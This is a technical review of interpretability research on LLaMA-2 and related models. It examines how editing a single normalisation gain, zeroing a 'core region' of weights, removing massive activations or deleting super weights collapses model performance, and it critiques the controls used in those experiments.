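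A network can learn to work with every gain at 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, trained LLaMA-style models with 120 million parameters, some with gains and some without. Leaving out all the gains, which amounts to fixing them at 1, raised the final loss by 0.028 nats at the same learning rate, and by 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate for the model without gains. Although these models are much smaller than LLaMA-2-13B, both increases are far below the 9.56 nats seen there after the reset. LLaMA-2-13B fails because its other weights, including the 15,360 matrix entries that the gain scales, were trained alongside a different value.

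### Four gains out of 414,720

The two edits in the main table covered four gains, three in layer 1 and one in layer 0, or about one in every 100,000 of the model's gains. The team reported no tests of the other 38 layers, of the normalisers before the feed-forward blocks or of the final normaliser. It also did not edit the gain of channel 4743, the other channel that stood out in the all-layer test. The experiment shows that one gain in this model has a very large effect. Only a sweep over all the gains could show how many others do, and neither paper reports one.

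The control channels, 2800 and 4200, are also a weak comparison because the team chose them at random, as in the work on BERT. A stricter control would have used other gains in layer 1 with similarly unusual trained values, or other channels that carry large activations. Without such a control, the results do not show whether channel 2100 is special because of its gain, its activations or the matrix rows that multiply it.

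The team also did not set the gain to 0, as Kovaleva and colleagues had done in BERT. If the trained gain is small and positive, the edits that broke the model all amplified the channel. Removing the channel from the block's input would change each matrix output by $-g_j n_j W_j$, which is one third as large as the change from the fourfold increase and opposite in direction. The attention block in layer 1 might hardly need channel 2100 and still fail when that channel is amplified, so the damage does not necessarily mean that the model needs this gain.

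All the single-gain results come from LLaMA-2-13B. The group also identified two outlier channels in LLaMA-2-7B but reported no single-gain edits to that model. Zhang and colleagues tested only these two models and acknowledge that larger models or other architectures might behave differently. Their table repeats the 2023 paper's figures, so the two papers count as one experiment.

The perplexities also come only from Chinese text, and perplexity per token is hard to compare across languages. In the 2024 paper, the unedited 13B model scores 3.599 on Greek and 7.447 on English, although it learned mostly from English. This is probably because its tokeniser splits Greek words into short pieces, many of which are easy to predict from the preceding ones. The same edit could therefore produce a quite different perplexity on English text. The sample about Fudan University shows that the edit seriously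 harms English output too, and it is the only evidence in either paper of how editing this gain affects a language other than Chinese.

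## 2023–2024: the proposal that language ability sits in one region of the weights

Zhao and colleagues proposed that about 1% of LLaMA-2's parameters form a core region for linguistic competence, the ability to understand and produce well-formed language. They presented the single-gain edits as the extreme case of this broader claim.

The idea came partly from the behaviour of fine-tuned models. After training on up to 5,000 instructions in Chinese, LLaMA answered Chinese questions but slipped into English, Japanese or Russian mid-sentence while staying coherent. The team suspected that all languages rely on some shared mechanism. If so, the same weights should matter in every language, including languages not used to find them. Removing an equal number of other weights should do little harm, and repairing the shared weights with text in one language should restore the others. The team's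 experiments broadly support these predictions.

### Two ways to find the region

In the 2023 paper, the core region consists of the weights that changed least when the team trained LLaMA-2 further in six separate runs. Each run used 100,000 samples in one language: Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean or Vietnamese. About 0.98% of the parameters changed by no more than 3% of their original value in all six runs.

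For the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues instead scored each parameter by how much the loss $L$ would change without it:

$$I_j = \left|\,L(\theta) - L(\theta \mid \theta_j = 0)\,\right|.$$

Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of its billions of parameters. A Taylor expansion gives a cheap estimate. Setting $\theta_j$ to 0 is a step of $-\theta_j$, so

$$L(\theta \mid \theta_j = 0) = L(\theta) - g_j\,\theta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_j\,\theta_j^2 - \dots,$$

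where $g_j$ and $h_j$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to $\theta_j$. Dropping everything after the linear term leaves

$$I_j \approx |g_j\,\theta_j|.$$

Training already computes the gradients, so the score adds almost no computation. The team summed the scores over training in the six languages and selected the top 1%, 3% or 5% of weights in each matrix, excluding the table of token vectors. The score estimates the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay in place. But removing 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model deletes about 200 million weights at once, so the score can only identify candidates, and the evidence has to come from removing them together.

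The papers use the labels "Top" and "Bottom" in opposite ways. The core region is "Bottom" in the 2023 paper, because its weights changed least, and "Top" in the 2024 paper, because its weights have the highest importance scores. Neither paper reports how much the two core regions overlap.

Both methods favour large weights. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1% but a weight of 0.001 by 100%, and the importance score is proportional to the weight's size. A natural control would be to remove the largest weights of each matrix regardless of their gradients, but the papers compare the core only with random weights and weights their own methods ranked lower.

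### Removing the core region

Zhang and colleagues set the core weights to 0 and measured perplexity in 30 languages. The table shows the LLaMA-2-7B results for Arabic, English and Greek. Of these, only Arabic was among the six languages used to find the region.

| Language | Intact | 1% of core weights | 3% of core weights | 5% of core weights | 3% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.771 | 67,579,496 | 127,208 | 112,505 | 7.895 |
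| English | 7.653 | 512,756 | 16,573 | 46,197 | 8.359 |
| Greek | 3.832 | 14,242,545 | 224,596 | 141,321 | 4.527 |

Removing the 3% with the lowest scores left perplexity on Arabic at 6.772. Removing the 3% with the highest scores raised perplexity above 16,000 in every language, in both the 7B and the 13B model. Similarly, disturbing 1% of the 13B model with the 2023 method raised perplexity on Chinese articles to 62,192, while disturbing a random 1% did little harm.

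Removing 1% did more damage than removing 3% or 5% in all 30 languages, although the larger sets contain the smaller one. The Arabic loss was 11.8 nats with 3% removed, fairly close to the 10.4 nats of uniform guessing. It rose to 18.0 nats with only 1% removed, which requires confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Perplexities of this size therefore don't reliably show how much language ability the removed weights held.

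### Retraining the damaged model

The team next zeroed 1% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights and trained the model on Chinese text from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. They kept the zeroed weights frozen at 0 in one version and let them change in the other. The table gives perplexity on Chinese articles from WeChat and on English web text.

| Chinese training samples | Chinese, frozen | Chinese, free | English, frozen | English, free |
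|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254,772,480 | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 |
| 2,000 | 674.1 | 6.05 | 158,431 | 14.4 |
| 20,000 | 20.7 | 6.56 | 32,506 | 19.0 |
| 50,000 | 9.13 | 6.18 | 12,455 | 31.6 |
| 200,000 | 6.25 | 5.60 | 5,302 | 448.8 |

Training on 2,000 Chinese samples restored both English and Chinese when the region was free to change. When the region was frozen, Chinese recovered slowly and English did not recover. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the region encodes competence common to all languages. They argued that a model regains every language if it can rebuild the region, but otherwise has to relearn the rules elsewhere from Chinese text, which gives it rules that suit only Chinese.

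The speed of the recovery suggests a different explanation. The 2,000 samples were in Chinese, and if each was at most 512 tokens long, as in another of the paper's experiments, together they held at most about a million tokens, compared with 2 trillion in LLaMA-2's pretraining. They cannot have taught the model English, so most of its English must have survived outside the region, in weights that the damaged network could not use properly. The same pattern had appeared in BERT in 2021, when brief fine-tuning made up for the loss of its outlier channels.

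The last row is hard to interpret because English also deteriorated in the free model, from 14.4 to 448.8. It also went from 14.0 to 488.4 when the team removed and froze the least important 1% instead. LLaMA-2 forgets English during long training on Chinese alone. The frozen model's English score of 5,302 therefore reflects both the original damage and ordinary forgetting, so the row for 2,000 samples is the better comparison. The frozen model's Chinese score also shows that the region is replaceable, since after 200,000 samples it was only 0.11 nats per token behind the free model's.

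Zhang and colleagues tested whether freezing the core could reduce forgetting. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 100,000 Arabic sentences, once with all weights free and once with the core (the top 5%) frozen. At the higher of two learning rates, both versions learned Arabic equally well, with perplexities of 3.566 and 3.557. Chinese perplexity rose to 563.4 with all weights free but only to 90.8 with the core frozen, while English perplexity ended at 20.6 and 18.8 respectively. At the lower rate, freezing made little difference. The result suggests that large changes to the core weights harm other languages, but the team did not try freezing a random 5% or the largest weights, which might also have reduced forgetting.

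### Sparing the outlier channels

The core region includes rows and columns that belong to the outlier channels (2100 and 4743 in the 13B model, 1512 and 2533 in the 7B), so these channels alone might cause the collapse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues zeroed the most important rows and columns of the attention and feed-forward matrices, first including the outlier channels and then excluding them.

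| Dimensions removed | 13B, outliers included | 13B, outliers spared | 7B, outliers included | 7B, outliers spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,218 | 11.08 | 848 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 | 72,594 | 57,308 |
| 5 | 41,841 | 590.9 | 48,002 | 44,730 |
| 10 | 62,580 | 513,998 | 62,760 | 73,425 |

(For the 13B model with ten dimensions removed and the outliers included, another table in the paper gives 465,740. Either figure means collapse.)

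When the team removed one dimension from the 13B model, sparing the outliers prevented about 91% of the added loss. When they removed ten, the model collapsed even with the outliers spared, whereas removing ten random dimensions raised perplexity only to about 7. In the 7B model, sparing the outliers hardly helped even when only three dimensions were removed. The team rightly concluded that other weights in the region matter too, at least when many are removed together.

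The outliers' share of the damage depends on the type of block. When the team removed ten dimensions from the feed-forward matrices alone, leaving the outliers in place cut the 13B model's perplexity from 524,868 to 45.4. When it removed ten dimensions tied to attention heads, leaving them in place made almost no difference (119.0 and 121.0). A single "core region" may therefore combine parts that fail for different reasons.

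### Regions for single languages

Zhang and colleagues also looked for weights that matter to only one language. They took the top 1% for each of the six languages and discarded any weight that was also in the highest or lowest 1% for another. Removing the remaining Russian weights from LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in Ukrainian, but by less than 10% in each of the other nine languages tested.

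Removing the other regions also affected similar languages, though the similarity was not always due to shared descent. Removing the Arabic region raised perplexity from 6.8 to 135.0 on Arabic and from 6.5 to 43.4 on Persian. Persian is not related to Arabic but uses a version of its alphabet, so this region may deal with letters and tokens more than with grammar. Removing the Korean region had its largest side effect on Japanese (10.9 to 15.1), which has a different script but a similar sentence structure. Removing the Chinese region raised perplexity on Chinese only from 8.6 to 12.1.

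On Arabic exam questions whose correct answer was not option A, removing the Arabic region cut accuracy from 25.6% to 1.5%, mostly because the edit made the model choose A. Its average probability for A rose from 0.36 to 0.64. The original 25.6% was about what guessing among four options would give, so the drop is weaker evidence of lost Arabic ability than its size suggests. On English questions, accuracy fell only from 42.5% to 39.3%.

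### Necessary for language, or for everything?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, made the central objection to the core-region claim, which is that Zhang and colleagues never checked whether removing the region harms language selectively. The region may therefore be crucial to the model's abilities in general. The collapse in 30 languages shows that the trained model needs these weights, but not that they encode language.

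Hanna and colleagues also objected to zeroing. Weights and activations are seldom exactly 0 normally, so zeroing them can push later layers into states that never occurred in training. The resulting failure may have little to do with what the zeroed part contributed. The objection is stronger for the outlier channels, whose values are extreme and, as work from 2024 showed, nearly constant.

Neurologists separate abilities by finding patients who have lost one and kept another. A similar test for LLaMA-2 would measure arithmetic, code or factual recall alongside grammar, and would include a search for a second set of weights whose removal harms reasoning but leaves grammar intact. It would also compare the core with other weights whose removal damages overall prediction equally. The edits would have to be mild, because a language model gives every answer by predicting tokens. At a perplexity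 of 100,000, no other ability can be measured, and this is also true after resetting the gain in layer 1.

Zhao and colleagues argued that language and knowledge are separate. Two versions of LLaMA-7B, trained on an extra 30 and 100 billion tokens of Chinese, wrote much better Chinese than the original but scored about the same on three exam benchmarks. Language ability can evidently improve without knowledge improving, but this result does not show where in the weights either is located.

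The team's best reply to its critics is the evidence from the single-language regions. Selecting weights with the same kind of score and zeroing them damaged Russian and Ukrainian but left Korean almost unaffected, so zeroing important weights does not always wreck a model. The experiment that spared the outliers also rules out the simplest alternative, that two unusual channels cause the whole collapse. However, the selection rule for single-language regions excludes weights that matter to several languages, including any that the model needs for all text. Those weights would fall in the core region whether or not they have anything to do with language.

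### Later searches for language regions

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and picked the 1% of units (each one channel at the output of one layer) that responded more strongly to the sentences. Zeroing these units made models continue "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, while zeroing random units did not. An equivalent search found specialised reasoning units in only 3 of 10 models. Hanna and colleagues replied that outlier channels could explain the language result, since comparing activations tends to pick out channels with huge values.

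The Fudan method produces the same collapse in newer models. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to six models from the LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Zeroing the 1% core of Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to 3,792,673, while removing weights specific to one language did less damage. Removing the core also made the models' internal vectors 60% less accurate at predicting the brain activity of people listening to a story. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this drop might partly reflect general damage. By "core" they mean only that the weights are important across the languages they trained on, and they call for tests that remove fewer weights and use controls matched for overall performance.

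Hanna and colleagues went beyond removal tests and searched five models for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task almost unaided while the rest of the model receives misleading input. Circuits for five tasks of grammar and word meaning had a median overlap of 0.15 with one another, compared with 0.11 with circuits for tasks such as recalling capital cities. This difference is too small to suggest a single language region. However, the grammar circuits did better on each other's tasks than on the other tasks, which hints at some shared mechanism.

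*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full dissociation test. The researchers tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons in the feed-forward blocks and replaced their activations with those from a slightly different problem, which keeps the values within their normal range. Disabling the neurons for one language task in this way lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% on average, and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. Disabling neurons for formal reasoning, such as arithmetic and code, lowered accuracy by 32.0% within that domain and 3.0% outside it. Zeroing the neurons gave similar results.

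These experiments support part of the Fudan proposal, since they show that large models contain neurons that matter mainly for language. But models without those neurons made mistakes of grammar and word form while largely keeping their ability to reason, whereas LLaMA-2-13B with one gain multiplied by four produced strings of meaningless fragments. The latter is more like the failure of something that all the model's computations share.

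## 2024: massive activations and single critical weights in other matrices

In 2024, three teams found that LLaMA models depend on a few extreme values in the residual stream and on the few weights that create them. In LLaMA-2-13B, one of these values is in channel 2100, whose gain the Fudan group had edited.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues recorded the residual stream after every layer while models processed ordinary text. In LLaMA-2-13B, about 99% of the values had a magnitude below 2, but two exceeded 700. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. The table gives means and standard deviations over 100 texts.

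| | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 1415 and 2533 | 2100 and 4743 |
| Tokens | The first token, and the first full stop or newline | The first token only |
| Largest value | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest value | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| First appearance | Output of layer 1 | Output of layer 3 |

For a text of 4,096 tokens, the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B holds about 21 million values after each layer, and only two of them are massive. Both belong to the first token, whatever word it is. The channels match the Fudan group's less completely in the 7B model, where both groups found channel 2533 but the Fudan group's other channel was 1512.

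In LLaMA-2-13B, layer 3 adds these values to the residual stream in one step. They stay almost constant until the last few layers, where they shrink.

RoBERTa's outlier channels were extreme in most or all tokens, whereas a massive activation appears in very few. Engineers working on quantisation had also described channels that are moderately large in many tokens. Sun and colleagues used a standard definition of these channels and found 10 in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of which contained a massive activation. A search for channels that are large in most tokens would therefore miss channel 2100.

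### Setting the activations to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues next changed the massive activations where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. In one experiment they set the activations to 0, and in the other they set each one to its average over 100 texts. They measured perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would score about 40%.

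| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to 0 | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The infinite perplexity probably means that a number exceeded the range the computer can store. Both models did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice tests, so the infinite value does not necessarily mean that the 7B model was damaged much more than the 13B model.

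Fixing an activation at its mean did not harm the models, even though an activation with the same value for every text carries no information about the text. Setting the activation to 0 removes the same information but also removes the constant value, and this made the models collapse. The models therefore depend on the constant value, which Sun and colleagues compare to a bias, a fixed number that a layer adds whatever its input.

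As a control, the team set the same number of roughly median-sized activations to 0, and performance did not drop. This is weak evidence, because the control changed each value by less than 1, while the main edit changed values by hundreds or thousands. The comparison between 0 and the mean is more informative.

### Attention sinks

The constant matters because of how attention works. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to run language models on endless text. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use keeps growing. Storing only the most recent keys and values limits memory use, but this method failed as soon as it discarded those of the first tokens.

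LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens when it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with newlines raised it only to 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Falcon-7B was less sensitive, and its perplexity rose from 12.12 to 17.90 without its first tokens.

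Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common they are. It counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average, which was true of about 92% of the heads in both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to the softmax, which forces the attention weights to sum to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant in the text must still put its attention somewhere. The first token is a convenient place, since every later token can see it. If the sink has weight $p$ and a value vector $v_{\text{sink}}$, the output of the head is

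$$p\,v_{\text{sink}} + \sum_{i \neq \text{sink}} p_i v_i, \qquad \sum_{i \neq \text{sink}} p_i = 1-p .$$

When $v_{\text{sink}}$ is small and $p$ is 0.9, the head adds very little to the stream. Removing the sink forces the other weights to sum to 1, so each grows by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, and the head adds ten times as much of the other tokens' values. Removing a sink can therefore do harm by amplifying signals that the head normally keeps weak.

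Gu and colleagues found support for this explanation by training models, with up to a billion parameters, whose attention weights do not have to sum to 1. No sinks appeared in these models. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), researchers have confirmed that sinks have small value vectors in several kinds of transformer, but it remains unclear how training makes these vectors small.

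### How a constant produces a sink

Sun and colleagues linked attention sinks to massive activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 1, and from layer 2 onwards attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. These tokens include the first full stop or newline as well as the first token, so a sink need not be at the start of the text.

The connection runs through RMSNorm. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two average values alone give the first token a root mean square of

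$$\sqrt{\frac{1277.5^2 + 787.8^2}{5120}} \approx 21 .$$

After division, the massive activations become about −61 and −38, while an ordinary value of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same normalised vector whatever the first word is. This vector also hardly changes if both massive activations grow or shrink by the same percentage, because the divisor changes with them.

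The query, key and value matrices turn this vector into an almost constant query, key and value. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, that the sink's key points away from the keys of ordinary tokens (cosine similarity about −0.55) and that the queries of ordinary tokens point towards it (about 0.50). Every token therefore gives the sink a high attention score. The value matrix shrinks the constant vector to almost nothing.

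What remains of the sink's value still affects the attention output. Sun and colleagues split this output in LLaMA-2-7B into the part from the sinks and the part from all other tokens. The part from the sinks was almost identical for every later token and very similar across texts, so the attention block in effect adds a small constant vector to each of them.

Gu and colleagues found that sinks disappeared from LLaMA-2-7B when the input was a single token repeated many times. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector depends on nothing else in the text. When all tokens are the same, attention returns the same result at every position, and each token develops the same massive activations as the first. Attention then spreads across all the tokens instead of concentrating on the first.

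Setting the massive activations to 0 undoes this arrangement. The divisor falls, so the first token's other 5,118 channels, which normalisation had reduced to almost nothing, return to ordinary size. Later layers probably then process the token like any other word. This edit raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-13B on books from the PG-19 collection to 4,759, close to the 5,158 that Xiao and colleagues measured on a PG-19 book after removing the first tokens' keys and values. The set-ups differ, but the similar damage suggests that both edits break the same mechanism.

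Sun and colleagues also tested whether models learn massive activations to obtain this constant. They trained a GPT-2 model in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. It performed as well as the standard GPT-2 but developed no massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra key. Massive activations still appeared with three simpler changes, two of which were an extra key and value fixed at 0 and a learned constant added to the attention output. The experiment supports the explanation for a small model trained on about 2 billion tokens, but the team did not repeat it at a larger scale.

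Sinks can also form without massive activations. A different team, Sun and colleagues at New York University, showed in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place.

### The neurons behind the activations

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, looked for the weights that create massive activations and traced the activations to the feed-forward block of one early layer. In LLaMA-2-13B this is layer 3, where they first appear.

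A neuron here is one coordinate of the long vector that the gate and up matrices produce and the down matrix maps back to the stream. Oh and colleagues gave each model the special token that marks the start of a text and picked the $k$ neurons with the largest values. The rows of the gate and up matrices that feed these neurons are the top-$k$ "massive weights". The name is slightly misleading, because each neuron has a whole row in each matrix. In Llama-3-8B, the top five comprise

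$$2 \times 5 \times 4{,}096 = 40{,}960$$

numbers, about 0.0005% of the model.

In one test, the team set the top five pairs of rows to 0. In the other, they kept those rows and set all the other rows of the same two matrices to 0. The table gives average perplexity on three collections of text, with average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests in brackets.

| Model | Intact | Top five set to 0 | Only top five kept |
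|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22 (73.0%) | 122.74 (39.4%) | 20.95 (71.0%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43 (80.1%) | 7,707.05 (38.9%) | 6.89 (59.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.61 (81.3%) | 1,134.77 (38.1%) | 5.81 (76.4%) |

In LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single neuron was enough to bring accuracy close to its original level. Oh and colleagues concluded that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights, but the experiment supports a narrower claim because it left all the other layers intact. It suggests that this block's main function is to create the massive activations, and that the rest of the model largely doesn't need whatever else the block does.

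Some models were much less fragile. Mixtral-8x7B lost considerable accuracy only after Oh and colleagues removed 50 neurons, and Phi-3-medium was also fairly robust. Gemma-2, which also normalises after each block, hardly changed even when they deleted the two matrices entirely. They found no attention sinks in Gemma-2 when the text lacked the special starting token.

They also found that fine-tuning can reduce a model's dependence on its massive weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps, training small added matrices and keeping the original weights frozen. They switched off the massive weights at random, less and less often as training went on. Afterwards they set the top three pairs of rows to 0. With a fine-tuning method called DoRA, the model trained this way scored 72.7% on the multiple-choice tests, compared with 40.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With another method, LoRA,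 the improvement was much smaller, from 40.4% to 47.7%. BERT had adapted to the loss of its outliers in a similar way.

### One entry of a matrix

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, narrowed the search to single entries of the down matrix. If $x_k$ is the value of neuron $k$ and $W_{jk}$ is the entry that connects it to channel $j$, the block adds

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k$$

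to that channel. (Here the token vectors are columns.) When one neuron and its entry are both extremely large, their product dominates the sum, and $y_j \approx W_{jk}x_k$.

This makes the entry easy to find from a single prompt. Yu and colleagues recorded the largest input and the largest output of the down matrix in every layer. In LLaMA-7B, the 2023 predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B, both spiked in layer 2. The input spike was at neuron 7003 and the output spike at channel 3968, so the entry that connects them is the candidate. They then set it to 0 and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly disappeared. Most models had at most three of these entries, which they named super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six.

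Yu and colleagues ran three experiments on LLaMA-7B. In the first, they set the super weight to 0. In the second, a control, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights. In the third, they removed the super weight but restored the massive activation where it normally first appears. Accuracy in the table is an average over seven tests.

| LLaMA-7B | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | Accuracy |
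|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.11% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.22% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211.11 | 763.65 | 35.14% |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 720.57 | 476.23 | 50.09% |

The control includes weights larger than the super weight, so size alone cannot explain the damage. This makes it a stronger control than the random channels in earlier studies.

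Yu and colleagues estimated that restoring the activation repaired about 42% of the lost accuracy, which is probably too high. On two of the seven tests, the restored model has the same score as the intact one to two decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence for a model with a perplexity of 720. On the other five tests, the repair is about 31%. The benefit appears even smaller when measured by perplexity. Removing the super weight added 5.36 nats to the loss on WikiText, and restoring the activation recovered only 0.52 nats, or about 10%.

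One possible reason is that the super weight acts on every token, as Yu and colleagues point out, so removing it can also affect tokens without a massive activation. Another is that they restored only one value. LLaMA-2-7B has massive activations at up to two tokens, and if LLaMA-7B is similar, one of them may not have been restored. The massive activation therefore accounts for part of the super weight's effect, but the experiment does not show how much.

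Surprisingly, the attention sinks survived the removal of super weights. Removing the super weight from LLaMA-7B reduced the model's massive activation by only 75%, and the remaining quarter may still be large enough to dominate normalisation and attract attention. If so, a model needs more than a sink, and may also need the sink's key and value to be close to what they were in training.

The damaged model predicted common words too often, as BERT had without its outliers. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact LLaMA-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

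Yu et al. and Oh et al. independently identified neuron 7678 in layer 3 of LLaMA-2-13B and neuron 7890 in layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B, but they edit the models differently. Oh et al. set a neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices to 0, which stops it from contributing to any channel, whereas Yu et al. remove the super weight, which cuts only the neuron's connection to one channel. In LLaMA-2-13B, that channel is 4743, not 2100.

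Later tests found exceptions. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), removing the largest down-matrix entries did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it.

### Comparing these edits with the gain reset

Sun and colleagues noticed that the Fudan group's critical gain was in channel 2100. They described the Fudan experiment as setting that weight to 0, but the group had reset it to 1 or multiplied it. The table compares the gain reset with the two removal edits from 2024.

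| Edit | Model | What it changes directly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one entry of the down matrix in layer 2 | LLaMA-7B | One channel of the feed-forward block's output, for every token | 5.67 to 1,211 (English) |
| Setting two activations to 0 after layer 3 | LLaMA-2-13B | Two channels of the residual stream, for the first token | 4.88 to 5,729 (English) |
| Resetting one gain to 1 in layer 1 | LLaMA-2-13B | One channel of the attention block's input, for every token | 5.865 to 83,224 (Chinese) |

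Removing the matrix entry or the activations deletes a signal that later layers depend on, whereas raising a gain leaves the signal in the residual stream and amplifies it in the input to one block. The result of one edit therefore does not predict the result of the other.

Resetting the gain to 1 amplifies the channel only if the trained gain was below 1. The Fudan results suggest it was, and later evidence from other models supports this. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) followed small models through training and found that the gain of a channel with a massive activation fell from about 1.0 to 0.69, while the median gain of ordinary channels ended at about 1.25. Resetting such a gain to 1 would amplify the channel by a factor of about 1.4, compared with probably more than 10 in LLaMA-2-13B.

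Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights of several models by factors of up to 3 and found that a suitable factor slightly improved accuracy, from 70.12% to 70.51% in LLaMA-7B. They chose the factor that scored best on the same tests, so the improvement may be due to chance, but the edit clearly did not destroy the model. By contrast, multiplying the gain of channel 2100 by 4 had reduced LLaMA-2-13B's text to fragments.

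The order of operations in RMSNorm helps to explain the difference. A larger super weight increases the activation before normalisation, and no normalised value in LLaMA-2-13B can exceed 71.6. An activation that is already 61 after normalisation therefore cannot grow much. The gain multiplies the channel after normalisation, so normalisation does not limit its effect.

The models also fail in different ways. Without its super weight, LLaMA-7B shifts towards predicting common words, and its WikiText loss of 7.1 nats is still well below that of uniform guessing. After the gain reset, LLaMA-2-13B does worse than uniform guessing. The languages and models differ, but the choice of text alone cannot explain such a large difference.

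Super weights do not depend on learned gains. Yu and colleagues found them in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose LayerNorm modules have no learned parameters. A model without normalisation gains can therefore still be fragile to the loss of one matrix entry.

The layers do not match either. In LLaMA-2-13B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 3, but the critical gain belongs to the attention block of layer 1. The first token does not yet have its massive activation when channel 2100 enters that block, so resetting the gain cannot be amplifying a value of several hundred or more. Massive activations also do not explain why the gain in layer 1 matters and the one in layer 0 does not, because they form after both layers.

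The reset may still affect the massive activations indirectly. The attention block in layer 1 changes the input to layer 3, and a disturbed input could stop layer 3 from creating the activations or make it create them in the wrong tokens. Ablations in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) suggest that the size of massive activations depends on the feed-forward block's input as well as on the block itself, since the RMSNorm in front of the block strongly influences their size. Alternatively, the altered attention output might directly damage the vectors of ordinary tokens.

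An experiment like the one on the super weight could distinguish between these possibilities, but none of the three teams tried it in 2024. Researchers would reset the gain, measure the massive activations after layer 3 and restore them to their usual values. If perplexity returned to normal, the damage would have come from the loss of the constant. If it stayed high, the reset would have harmed something else.

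## 2025–2026: whether the fragility appears in other models

No published study appears to have repeated the single-gain test on Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo or any later family, or to have independently checked the original figures for LLaMA-2-13B. The perplexity of 83,224 therefore comes from one group's work with one model. Researchers have tried related edits on dozens of models, such as removing massive activations, silencing a few outputs of the feed-forward blocks or zeroing single matrix entries. Their results show how often a tiny edit wrecks a model, but not whether changing a single gain can.

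### Removing massive activations from more models

In 2024, Sun and colleagues measured the damage from zeroing massive activations only in LLaMA-2. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, extended the test to 18 models. They put the start token before each text and set the massive activations to 0 where these first appear. The table gives WikiText perplexity for 14 of the models.

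| Model | Intact | Activations set to 0 | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.8 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 2.3 |
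| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 0.04 |
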